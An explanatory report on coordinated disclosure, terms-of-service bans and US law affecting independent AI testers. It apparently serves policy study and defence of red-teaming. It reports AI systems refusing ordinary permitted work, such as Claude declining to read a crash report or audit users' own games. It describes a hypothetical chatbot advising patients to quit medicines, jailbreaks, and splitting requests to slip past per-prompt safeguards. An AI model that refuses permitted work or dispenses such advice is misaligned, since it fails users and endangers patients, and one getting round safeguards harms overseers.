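# Coordinated flaw disclosure and legal safe harbor for independent AI testers

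## What independent testers do and how software flaws are disclosed

Independent AI testers are people outside an AI company who probe its released systems for flaws and report what they find. They mostly test general-purpose systems, including chatbots, image generators, and models that other firms build into their own products. Company terms often forbid this testing, the law around it is unclear, and testers who find a flaw may not know whom to tell. Security researchers faced similar difficulties with ordinary software. Over about thirty years, they and software vendors developed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes after an agreed time. AI testers have adopted parts of this routine, but they have no process as well established. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind a shared form for reporting AI flaws,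 describes AI flaw reporting as "decades behind" its software counterpart.

### Who tests released systems

A developer's employees test its systems in-house, while commissioned testers work from outside, under contract or by invitation. Independent testers are neither employed nor commissioned by the developer. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* lists several kinds of commissioned work at OpenAI: a Red Teaming Network, whose members attack systems on purpose to expose new risks; assessments by specialists, including AI safety institutes; and research that OpenAI funds or joins. OpenAI has agreed to all of this work. Independent testers have no such agreement with the developer, so they face most of the disputes over banned accounts, legal threats and misdirected reports.

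Longpre and colleagues give four reasons in the FLARE-AI paper for having independent testers as well as those whom companies pay: there are far more potential testers outside a company than inside it, they bring expertise and perspectives that the company lacks, they have no conflict of interest, and they can respond quickly when a new problem appears. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) puts the most emphasis on conflicts of interest, since a company that picks its own auditors can favor those who share its outlook. It also lists what outsiders had already found in released systems: weaknesses in languages with little training data, techniques that persuaded models to break their rules, and ways to remove safety training through a company's own customization service. The paper acknowledges that employees remain better placed for some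 of the work, because rigorous testing often needs access to a model's internals, which companies seldom give to outsiders.

Ordinary software offers partial evidence that outside researchers still matter when companies have powerful AI tools for finding their own flaws. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find software vulnerabilities. Independent researchers did not get access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these firms more than doubled the vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get the model. Outside researchers were no more likely than before to stop working, but they shifted to code the model had not reached. Those who had worked only on the favored firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities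 in it and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code. Mosk counted software vulnerabilities, which a firm can search for systematically in its own code, and it is not obvious that a firm can find a chatbot's strange behavior the same way.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

The terms for what testers find come from different professions, and people use them loosely. Longpre and colleagues define four of them in the FLARE-AI paper. A *flaw*, the broadest term, is any set of conditions or behaviors that makes it possible to breach a written or unwritten policy about the safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. It need not involve an attacker or have hurt anyone yet. An *incident* is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. *Hazard* and *vulnerability* both mean roughly a set of conditions that may lead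 to an incident, but safety engineers use *hazard*, while security professionals use *vulnerability* for threats to software.

The definition of a flaw broadens an older definition of a software vulnerability. CERT/CC, the coordination center for software vulnerabilities at Carnegie Mellon University, uses nearly identical wording in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, except that the policy in question must be a security policy. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) program, which issues the standard catalogue numbers for vulnerabilities, has a still narrower definition. It requires that somebody be able to exploit the weakness and that the exploit damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that gives cruel or dangerous answers to an ordinary user.

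*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw differently, as any unexpected model behavior outside the intent and scope that the model's designers have defined. A report can then be checked against a document, but whether a behavior counts as a flaw depends on how much the developer chose to write down. Cattell and colleagues therefore want developers to publish much fuller statements of intent and scope. Because the FLARE-AI definition includes "implicit" policies, a tester can report a behavior that nobody thought to prohibit, though this leads to more argument about whether the unwritten policy exists.

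### How a software vulnerability becomes public

CERT/CC describes coordinated disclosure as a process in which participants repeatedly ask what to do with the information they have, who else needs it, and when. The process ends when no further action is needed and no one else needs to be told. The names of the participants' roles also appear in the AI debate. The finder discovers the vulnerability and the reporter notifies the vendor, though these are often the same person. The vendor makes or maintains the product, and the deployer, such as a hospital that runs the software, has to install the fix. Sometimes a coordinator is also involved.

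Disclosure begins when a tester finds a flaw and reports it privately. The tester describes what happened and how to reproduce it, then sends the report to the vendor, a coordinator, or a bug bounty program, which pays for each valid report. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams who received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024.

The vendor then validates the report, since many reports either lack the details needed to reproduce the problem or describe one the vendor already knows about. Development teams rarely have time for all the valid reports at once, so the vendor ranks them, which security people call triage. Next, the vendor develops and tests a patch, or advises users on a workaround if a patch is impossible, and the reporter confirms that the solution works.

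During this time everyone involved keeps the vulnerability secret, under what the field calls an embargo, because publication informs attackers as well as defenders. Mosk cites earlier work in which attacks on a vulnerability rose by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. But CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties join and as the weeks pass. A second researcher may also find the same vulnerability independently. If attackers are already using it, there is a strong reason to publish sooner.

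When the embargo ends, the parties publish an advisory, usually with a CVE number and credit to the finder. Deployers are then expected to install the patch, but nothing guarantees that they do. Mosk notes that a vendor's fix does not show whether or when users applied it.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets public disclosure at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Serious threats or evidence of attacks shorten the period, and repairs that require changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system lengthen it. CERT/CC considers 45 days already hard for a large organization to meet and sees no benefit in a shorter limit. It also opposes waiting until there is a fix because, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible route to publication often feel forced to go public on their own to put pressure on the vendor. On this view, the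 deadline also protects vendors, though they do not always agree.

A coordinator is useful when a vulnerability is in a component that many companies use. If one reporter and five vendors all deal directly with one another, they need fifteen lines of communication, but with a coordinator in the middle they need only six. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, when the center accepts a report, it contacts the vendor and starts planning for publication. If the vendor answers, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a patch and warn companies further down the supply chain, which where possible receive the patch privately before the public hears of it. If the vendor does not answer, CERT/CC tries to alert those companies itself, sends the vendor a reminder, and publishes. Vendors may add a statement to the published note even when they disagree with it. The center can also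 turn a case down, and it does not promise to publish everything.

### What counts as good faith

Security researchers and criminals may both start by getting into a computer in a way its owner did not intend. A 2022 US Department of Justice policy on when to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, distinguishes them by defining good-faith security research. The researcher must gain access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, do so "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public," and use the resulting information mainly to make that class of device or online service, or the people who use it, safer. Looking for vulnerabilities in order to extort the owner does not qualify, whatever the person calls their work. The policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors, and how far it protects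 anyone is a separate legal question.

Two details of the wording matter for AI. The research must be meant to benefit a whole class of products, so a researcher who tests one company's system to protect its competitors' users is still acting in good faith. The definition also covers only research into security flaws or vulnerabilities. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed extending it to research that draws out any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy (its list of permitted and forbidden uses) would normally disallow. Their proposal has no official standing.

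### Where AI flaws depart from the software pattern

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a vulnerability is a specific defect that someone can repair, but many AI flaws don't fit that description. A buffer overflow, a programming error in which data spills past the memory set aside for it, has a location in the code, while a model's undesirable behavior usually has none. Cattell and colleagues write that the remedy may be to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. One bad output also establishes little, since every model is expected to make some mistakes. In their example, a report that a spam filter let one email through is nearly useless, and thousands of such reports may only lead the vendor to update its training data, but a report that describes an easy way to get past the filter is valuable. Most cases fall between expected mistakes and outputs that a developer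 cannot accept even once. In those cases the tester needs statistics to establish a flaw, whereas a demonstration is enough to establish a buffer overflow.

Companies run most consumer AI models on their own servers, so a repair reaches every user at once without anyone installing an update. But users cannot see which version they are using, and after the company changes the model, outsiders can no longer reproduce the problem or easily show that it existed.

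Testers and companies may also disagree about whether a behavior is a flaw at all. Cattell and colleagues discuss the models that Facebook used to find hate speech and harassment, which enforced intricate rules for billions of people. An outsider could collect wrong decisions that look damning but reflect only the ordinary error rate. The company could also reject a sound report by claiming that the system was operating within its normal limits, which the outsider cannot check. The first mistake erodes trust in a system that works, and the second leaves a real problem in place. Better measurement would settle some of these disputes but not all. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge in the FLARE-AI paper that defining a reportable flaw is a normative choice about acceptable AI behavior, and that others may dispute their choice.

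Companies have not settled whether AI vulnerabilities are distinct from traditional ones either. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, treats this as an open question. Vendors need new policies if AI vulnerabilities are distinct, but existing policies are enough if each one can be restated as a breach of a familiar security goal. The study found that 36% of AI vendors had no disclosure channel. Vulnerabilities defined by security goals were the most consistently in scope, at 91%, compared with 71% for prompt injection, in which text planted in a model's input overrides its instructions. Treating AI vulnerabilities as traditional ones makes some sense for prompt injection, because there is an attacker and the harm is often theft or intrusion. It makes much less sense when a model misleads its users with no attacker involved.

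Many AI products run on the same few models, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model could recur across dozens of products and services. Such a flaw is like a faulty software component, which the supplier can repair for everyone downstream. Flaws that affect models trained separately by different developers, as some attacks on chatbots do, are harder to fix because no common supplier can issue a patch and each developer has to find its own remedy. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute, says that a person who finds a problem in one system is not checking which other vendors share it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) concludes that AI needs its own coordination centers, able to route a report to every party that could help with a fix.

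### An invented case: the medicine advice

In an invented case, an independent tester holds long conversations with a chatbot in a language other than English, posing as a patient who takes several prescribed medicines. The chatbot's early answers are sensible, but after several dozen exchanges it begins advising her to stop taking the medicines. She finds the same problem in some conversations with two other developers' chatbots, but cannot reproduce it in English.

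She has not broken into anything or taken anyone's data, so the CVE definition of a vulnerability does not apply. The behavior is a flaw under the FLARE-AI definition if one accepts that a chatbot for the general public is subject to at least an unwritten policy against talking patients out of their treatment. It is also a hazard, but whether it is an incident depends on what has happened to real patients, which she cannot see. It is certainly an incident if a real patient has stopped a medicine and come to harm. It may be one as soon as a real patient has received the advice, because the definition also counts a breach of policy.

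Each developer could respond that its chatbot tells users to consult a doctor and that models make mistakes in long conversations. To rebut this, she would need to run many conversations and count how often the advice appears. The right fix is also unclear. A developer might retrain the model, limit the length of conversations, or block medical advice in that language, though a block would also cut off people who get good answers. If she writes to only one developer, users of the other two chatbots remain exposed.

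The embargo is poorly suited to this case. In software, it keeps information about a vulnerability from attackers while the vendor works on a patch. Here no attacker is waiting, and patients who hear of the problem can protect themselves the same day by ignoring the chatbot and calling a pharmacist, which is a reason to publish early. The reason to give the developers time first is that the tester may be wrong about how common the behavior is, and the developers' records could show whether she is.

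## Terms of service, account suspensions and appeals

The tester in the invented case must repeat her conversations many times on each of the three chatbots to show how often the dangerous advice appears, so she needs all three accounts to stay open. Each company decides who may hold an account and what the holder may ask for. A company that objects to her testing can close her account without going to court.

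### How a test can end in a suspension

Longpre and colleagues observed in their 2024 safe harbor paper that prominent commercial chatbots require an account and show their answers only to the user who asked. By contrast, most people can use a search engine without logging in, and anyone can read the public posts on a social network. Chatbot developers therefore have more control over who studies their systems than earlier online companies had, and outsiders learn little about a chatbot unless they question it themselves.

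The main exception is a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. In 2024 outside testing was concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run locally without an account that could be suspended, and on OpenAI's models, which were powerful and popular and whose usage policy OpenAI often enforced laxly. Llama 2's license still ended a user's access if the model's outputs served as material in an intellectual property lawsuit. A downloaded model is also an imperfect substitute for a company's product, because it lacks the filters and instructions the company adds.

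Anyone who opens an account accepts the terms of service, and breaching the usage policy also breaches those terms. The company can respond by closing the account or taking legal action. This is a problem for testers, who often need to see the outputs that a usage policy forbids. To learn whether a chatbot will help someone plan self-harm, for example, a tester has to ask it for that help, and the rule against asking applies whatever the reason.

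Companies find such requests mostly with automated tools. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists classifiers (models that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known material. OpenAI then assesses the accounts and conversations they flag. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, monitors use in a similar way and also runs safeguards that can block an answer while the model is producing it. According to its *Usage Policy*, a block does not by itself mean that the user has broken a rule.

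When an answer fails to appear, a tester outside the system often cannot tell whether a filter caught the question, the model refused, or the interface cut the reply short. The difference matters for a report because a model that gives dangerous advice behind a working filter has a different flaw from one that declines to give it.

The penalties range from a warning to permanent account closure, with slower service, usage limits and temporary suspension in between. Anthropic reserves the right to impose any of them even when it only suspects a violation. Companies differ in whether they let users challenge the decision.

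### Seven developers compared in 2024

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven developers. They gave full, partial or no credit on each point in a table that omitted xAI, the developer of Grok.

| Developer and system | Public API or open model | Researcher access program | Bug bounty | Legal safe harbor | Discloses how it enforces its policy | Gives reasons for enforcement | Appeal |
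|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
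| Cohere, Command | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |

No developer earned full credit for a safe harbor, for giving reasons or for appeals. Google and Inflection gave users some explanation for blocking a request, but neither identified exactly what was wrong with it. OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney offered an appeal, but none published enough about its criteria for a researcher to know whether testing the system would count as a defense.

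The table may overstate how useful the bug bounties were to AI testers, because the bounties mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. They usually excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The paper's text lists Anthropic among the companies with a bounty, but its table does not.

Cohere had the most permissive written usage policy. It allowed deliberate stress testing and adversarial attacks, provided that users immediately reported any forbidden output and used it only to document the attack. OpenAI's position was less clear. The company had said publicly that outsiders should be able to evaluate its models, particularly for safety and bias problems, but its usage policy banned much of what this involves. Longpre and colleagues wrote to ask the company how research exemptions worked and received no reply.

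### What the terms forbid now

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as threats, weapons development and the promotion of self-harm. The policy does not define unsolicited safety testing, but on a plain reading the phrase covers nearly everything that independent testers do, since the company did not ask them to test. A copy of the policy printed on 3 October 2025 already contains the ban. In 2024 OpenAI extended a legal safe harbor to some academic research on model safety, but the usage policy does not mention it.

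One passage in the policy allows "model evaluation and benchmarking," but it belongs to rules against using OpenAI's models to train competing ones, so it probably does not lift the ban on safety testing. OpenAI may also grant exceptions case by case, which apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions. A tester who obtained one would give up some independence to get the company's permission.

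OpenAI's separate terms of use forbid users from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" and from extracting output automatically. The automation rule is a particular problem for the medicine tester, who might need several hundred long conversations and is not allowed to use a script to hold them.

Anthropic's ban is narrower. It prohibits deliberately getting around the guardrails, including by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs," unless Anthropic has authorized it beforehand. The policy also asks users to report outputs they believe are inaccurate, biased or harmful, by email or through a button in the product. It expressly allows security research on the researcher's own systems, on other systems with the owner's authorization, or within an official bounty or disclosure program. That allowance covers people who use Claude to examine other systems, so someone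 testing Claude still needs Anthropic's authorization to jailbreak it. Anthropic's commercial terms, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*, also forbid customers to reverse engineer the service.

The same test can therefore clearly violate one company's terms and arguably not another's. The medicine tester breaks OpenAI's rule as soon as she begins, because her testing is unsolicited and concerns safety. At Anthropic, she can reasonably argue that she has broken no rule, since she asks the kind of questions a patient would ask and never tries to defeat a safeguard. If she found that a certain misleading prompt made the advice appear more often and began using it on purpose, she would be much closer to violating Anthropic's terms.

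The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reported in October 2026 that trying to get past a model's safeguards can put an account at risk on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. Google can restrict access to Gemini after repeated violations, and in some cases it restricts the user's whole Google account. Many people also use that account for email, so testing Gemini from a personal login is riskier than testing a service that has a separate login. A restricted user can appeal by following the instructions in Google's notice, and some of Google's developer tools have their own appeal form. The 2024 comparison found no appeals process at Google, so the company seems to have added one since.

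Meta's 2024 terms let the company alone decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, and let it withdraw permission to use even a model the researcher had already downloaded. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users in its 2024 terms that if they knowingly infringed intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Both companies may have changed their terms since.

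### Documented cases

Reid Southen, an artist, tested Midjourney's image generator for what he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem." Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds and barred the credit cards and email addresses behind banned accounts, so each return took more effort and the total cost came to hundreds of dollars. Longpre and colleagues regard Midjourney's changes to its terms as a way of deterring this kind of analysis. Southen co-wrote their paper, so its account of his suspensions is partly his own.

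The same paper states that, to its authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had also suspended researchers' accounts during public interest research, though Midjourney did so most often. It withholds nearly all the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. This is understandable, but it means that nobody else can check what the researchers asked the models to do or how many researchers there were.

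In September 2024 OpenAI warned some users who had asked its new model, o1-preview, about its reasoning. The model works through a problem before answering, and OpenAI kept the full record of that reasoning hidden. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* describes emails telling users that their requests had attempted "to circumvent safeguards" and that they could lose access to the model after further violations. Some recipients believed the phrase "reasoning trace" had triggered the warning, and others blamed the word "reasoning" alone. OpenAI gave safety reasons for hiding the record and acknowledged that hiding it also preserved a competitive advantage. The AI researcher Simon Willison objected that developers need to see how a model has handled their prompts. The episode suggests that a rule against circumventing safeguards can become very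 broad when the safeguard also protects a trade secret.

In the case that drew most attention in October 2026, OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher who uses the name log4j. This happened on 23 October, about two days after the researcher published a series of posts about gaining full control of a 2025 Samsung television to see what data it collected. According to *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese business site CafeF, OpenAI's notice cited only "Cyber Abuse" and included a button for appeals. The researcher claims to have lost about $500 and to have used OpenAI's tools only for reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates) on a personal machine, never to find or exploit a vulnerability.

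The only source for the cause of the closure is log4j. The post announcing the closure did not mention the television, and Kiến Thức found that OpenAI had not confirmed by 28 October which activity led it to flag the account. The closest thing to a reply came from OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni. He wrote on X that nobody should lose an account simply for reverse engineering a device, that the blocks were largely accidental, and that OpenAI was fixing the problem, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. He was commenting on the restrictions in general, so his remarks do not establish why OpenAI closed this account.

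Six months earlier, a security firm's researchers had gone further with the same kind of device. They gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a foothold in a Samsung television's browser and had it find a way to full control (Phan 2026). Phan thanks OpenAI for partnering on the project. The partnership may have made the difference, but the two cases can't be strictly compared because the closure of log4j's account is unexplained. CafeF could not establish whether log4j had applied to Daybreak, OpenAI's program for vetted cyber defenders, or to any similar scheme. On 24 October another user asked OpenAI to state whether people may take control of their own devices with an ordinary account, and CafeF found no public answer.

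Neither case is strictly independent AI testing. log4j says the closed account was used only to examine other companies' software. The firm wanted to find out how far Codex could get, but it worked as OpenAI's partner. The closure of log4j's account is still relevant to independent testers, who could face the same category label and the same appeal button.

Anthropic's users reported similar trouble that autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* collected complaints that Claude had refused to examine an ordinary Windows crash report or review the security of users' own games. In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026), a former staff member of the outlet describes being blocked from running checks on software he was writing. The checks went through after he switched to an older Claude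 model. Another user reportedly lost an account over reverse engineering and then got it back. Many of these reports come from forums, and some of the users may have had worse motives than they admitted, but the former staff member's case is hard to explain as anything but a false alarm.

### What an appeal can achieve

Users appeal to OpenAI through the link in the notice or, failing that, a web form. OpenAI's help page asks for the account's ID numbers and any relevant context about how the person used the service. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* asks for further items, including the dates of any suspected break-in and details of unauthorized card charges. Most of these items suit customers whose accounts were taken over. The request for context is the only place for a tester to explain why they deliberately made forbidden requests.

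Little is known about how OpenAI decides appeals against account closures. One user reported receiving a form-letter rejection in under an hour, and another reported being reinstated about 20 minutes after repeated appeals. CafeF, which relays both stories, notes that nobody has verified them and that OpenAI has published no figures on such closures.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. For the previous six months, it had reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Appeals amounted to about 3.5% of bans in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from roughly 3% to nearly 11%. Anthropic's detection may have started catching more innocent users as bans grew about eightfold, or its reviewers may have become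 more willing to admit mistakes.

These numbers cover every kind of violation, including the use of Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and do not separate researchers from other users. They are also a poor guide to the overall rate of wrongful bans, because most banned users never appeal. Some are abusers who know why they lost access, and others may have been innocent but switched to another company's chatbot. A tester who wants to study Claude in particular cannot switch so easily, and the usage policy forbids using a different account to get around a ban.

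### Why testers and abusers look alike

US prosecutors' definition of good-faith research depends on the researcher's purpose and later use of the results. A company reviewing a flagged conversation usually knows neither. It sees the prompts, the account details and perhaps a pattern of use. Someone checking whether a model will explain how to make a poison types much the same words as someone who wants the poison. Trying several wordings until one works is equally consistent with a careful test and a determined attack.

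Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, drawing on the *New York Times*, reports that in 2026 Anthropic cut off several users whose requests resembled work on biological weapons. One of them had reached Claude from an unsupported region through computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Another case involved a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, partly to study how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Such research can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not tell whether the users meant harm. It closed the accounts because the users had combined sensitive work with efforts to hide their locations and activities.

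Concealment is a sensible warning sign in that setting, and there is a strong case for acting on it when the possible harm is a weapon. It is less useful for sorting AI testers. The medicine tester poses as a patient to learn what patients hear, and a chatbot might answer differently if she said she was a researcher. Splitting a project into small requests is similarly ambiguous. Tom's Guide describes it as a way to get a dangerous project past safeguards that judge each prompt on its own, but a tester who varies one detail at a time also sends many small, innocent-looking requests.

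A company that wrongly lets an abuser continue can contribute to serious harm. AI Central's *The Criminalization of AI* reproduces Anthropic's summary of one such case, in which a criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal personal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT* describes accounts that OpenAI caught refining malware and running scams. These people could easily have invoked a rule that exempted anyone who claimed to be doing research.

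The harm from wrongly banning a tester is less visible. The tester loses money, access, and often other work, since many researchers use the same account for unrelated projects. The system's users lose the benefit of whatever the tester would have found. Longpre and colleagues add that bans discourage honest people from examining weaknesses that malicious people continue to exploit. A criminal can breach the terms by opening another account after a ban, which a university researcher who takes the terms seriously won't do.

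Companies have reason to worry more about missing a criminal than about banning a legitimate tester. A missed criminal may bring the company bad press, while a flaw that goes undiscovered because a tester was banned draws no coverage. This probably pushes companies toward closing accounts in doubtful cases, although OpenAI's lax enforcement in 2024 shows that they do not always enforce all their rules. Longpre and colleagues accept that a company cannot exempt researchers from moderation without some form of review. They think the problem is manageable if trusted outside bodies vet researchers in advance or an independent reviewer hears appeals afterward.

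The medicine tester's conversations are her evidence, so the timing of a ban would matter as much as the ban itself. If a developer closed her account after two hundred conversations and she had saved none, she would have to report the flaw to that developer from memory. Kiến Thức advises users of all three large chatbots to export their data regularly while their accounts still work, because a closure can cut them off from their conversation history.

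## Which laws can reach an AI tester

The most likely penalty for an AI tester is a closed account, but a company can also sue, and in some cases a prosecutor can bring charges. Three bodies of US law matter most to people who test a hosted chatbot: contract law; the anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA); and the ban on breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, which is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Contract law poses the greatest risk to the medicine tester, because she clearly broke at least one company's terms, and section 1201 poses the least. Laws against sexual images of children do not concern her, but someone who tests an image generator can commit a serious crime under them just by keeping such images as evidence.

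### Breach of contract

US courts generally enforce terms of service that a user has clicked to accept. To win damages from the medicine tester, a company would have to prove that she broke the terms and that the breach caused it a loss. Only the company can sue, and breaking a private contract is not in itself a crime.

OpenAI could easily prove the breach, but proving a loss would be harder. A few hundred conversations use some computing time, but she may already pay for that through a subscription. The main harm to the company would be bad publicity when she publishes, and contract law is poorly suited to recovering that loss. The social network X tried in 2023, when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had breached X's terms by collecting posts for its reports on hate speech. X claimed tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. In *X Corp. v. Center for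 Countering Digital Hate* (2024), Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for what it had published, and X appealed.

Companies do better against commercial rivals. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that hiQ, which copied public LinkedIn profiles to sell analyses of them, had probably not violated the CFAA. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. So a contract claim can succeed where an anti-hacking claim fails. The medicine tester sells nothing and competes with nobody, so her position is closer to the nonprofit's than to hiQ's. She would probably owe little or nothing, but she would still need a lawyer, and a university might drop her project after receiving a threatening letter.

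### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. A first offense with no aggravating circumstances carries up to a year in prison. The victim can also sue, usually only if losses total at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the intrusion.

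For years researchers worried that a company could define "authorization" in its terms of service, so that anyone who broke the terms also broke a criminal law. The Supreme Court removed much of that worry in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own valid login to look up a license plate for money, against department rules. The majority held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the database was open to him and only his purpose was forbidden. It observed that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who break their employers' computer rules. But a footnote left open whether only a technical barrier can make an area off-limits or whether a contract or policy can too, so a company could still argue that its terms do.

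In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a lower court had already considered something close to AI testing. Researchers planned to test job sites' algorithms for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. The court concluded that breaking the terms in this way would not violate the CFAA. The medicine tester similarly invents a patient and uses the chat window open to every customer, so her risk under the CFAA is low.

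A tester's legal risk would rise if a developer banned her and she came back. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power, a firm that collected Facebook users' data with their permission, accessed Facebook's computers without authorization when it continued after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The court distinguished this from merely violating terms of use. A tester who opens a second account after a clear personal notice to stay away is therefore at greater risk than one who breaks a rule on an account that is still open. The risk would be greater still for someone who used prompts to obtain other customers' conversations, since those are off limits to any user. A jailbreak that produces only a forbidden answer is harder to classify, because the answer did not exist on the company's computers until the model wrote it.

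### OpenAI's accusation against the New York Times

A company may describe prompting as hacking, as OpenAI did after the *New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper had attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles nearly word for word. In a motion of 26 February 2024, OpenAI alleged that the *Times* had paid someone to hack its products. OpenAI said the person had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the examples, and had exploited a bug and used deceptive prompts that violated its terms. A lawyer for the newspaper replied that the *Times* had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

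OpenAI accused the *Times* of hacking in a motion to dismiss parts of the newspaper's lawsuit, not in a claim of its own, so the judge did not need to rule on the accusation. Judge Sidney Stein decided the motion in April 2025, dismissing some claims and letting the main copyright claims proceed. He made no finding that the newspaper had broken a computer-misuse law, so the decision gives testers no precedent either way. But the episode shows that a company can describe typing prompts into its product as a "hack" in a public court filing, and an individual researcher would have far less money than the *Times* to answer such a charge.

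### What the Justice Department's policy leaves open

The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy tells federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against good-faith security researchers. The department also said at the time that violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service, such as by creating a fictional account on a hiring or housing site, is not enough by itself to justify a federal charge. This second statement helps the medicine tester more, because the flaw she found is not a security flaw.

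The policy does not stop companies from suing, because Congress gave them that right under the CFAA and the department cannot remove it by instructing its own lawyers. It also does not bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer-crime laws. A future attorney general could withdraw it, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. It covers only the CFAA, so it gives no protection against a charge under section 1201 or any other law.

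HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, raised a different objection, that the definition of good faith covers research into security flaws and vulnerabilities, while much AI testing is about neither. A researcher who shows that a hiring model prefers men has exposed a serious flaw, but not one an intruder could use. According to Johnson's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026), HackerOne pushed the department for guidance on how the policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, praised the policy for making security researchers comfortable about testing, but said that "it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." The department gave no further guidance, so HackerOne turned to companies' voluntary promises not to sue.

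### What section 1201 prohibits

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 to help copyright owners who were putting films, music and software behind digital locks. A plaintiff must show that a technical measure effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Under the statute, a measure does this if a person must apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access. A password prompt is the standard example. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant circumvented the measure, meaning avoided, bypassed, removed, deactivated or impaired it without the owner's authority.

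Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act instead of proving a loss. That worries testers because an automated test may involve thousands of prompts. Prosecutors can bring charges only if the defendant acted willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which rules out most academic work.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, can exempt certain kinds of activity for the following three years. Petitioners must show that the prohibition will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works (Federal Register, 2024). The Librarian also weighs five statutory factors, including the effects on research and on the market for the works. An exemption for good-faith security research was already in force when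 AI researchers applied for one of their own, but it was unclear whether its wording covered tests for bias or discrimination.

### Who asked for an AI exemption

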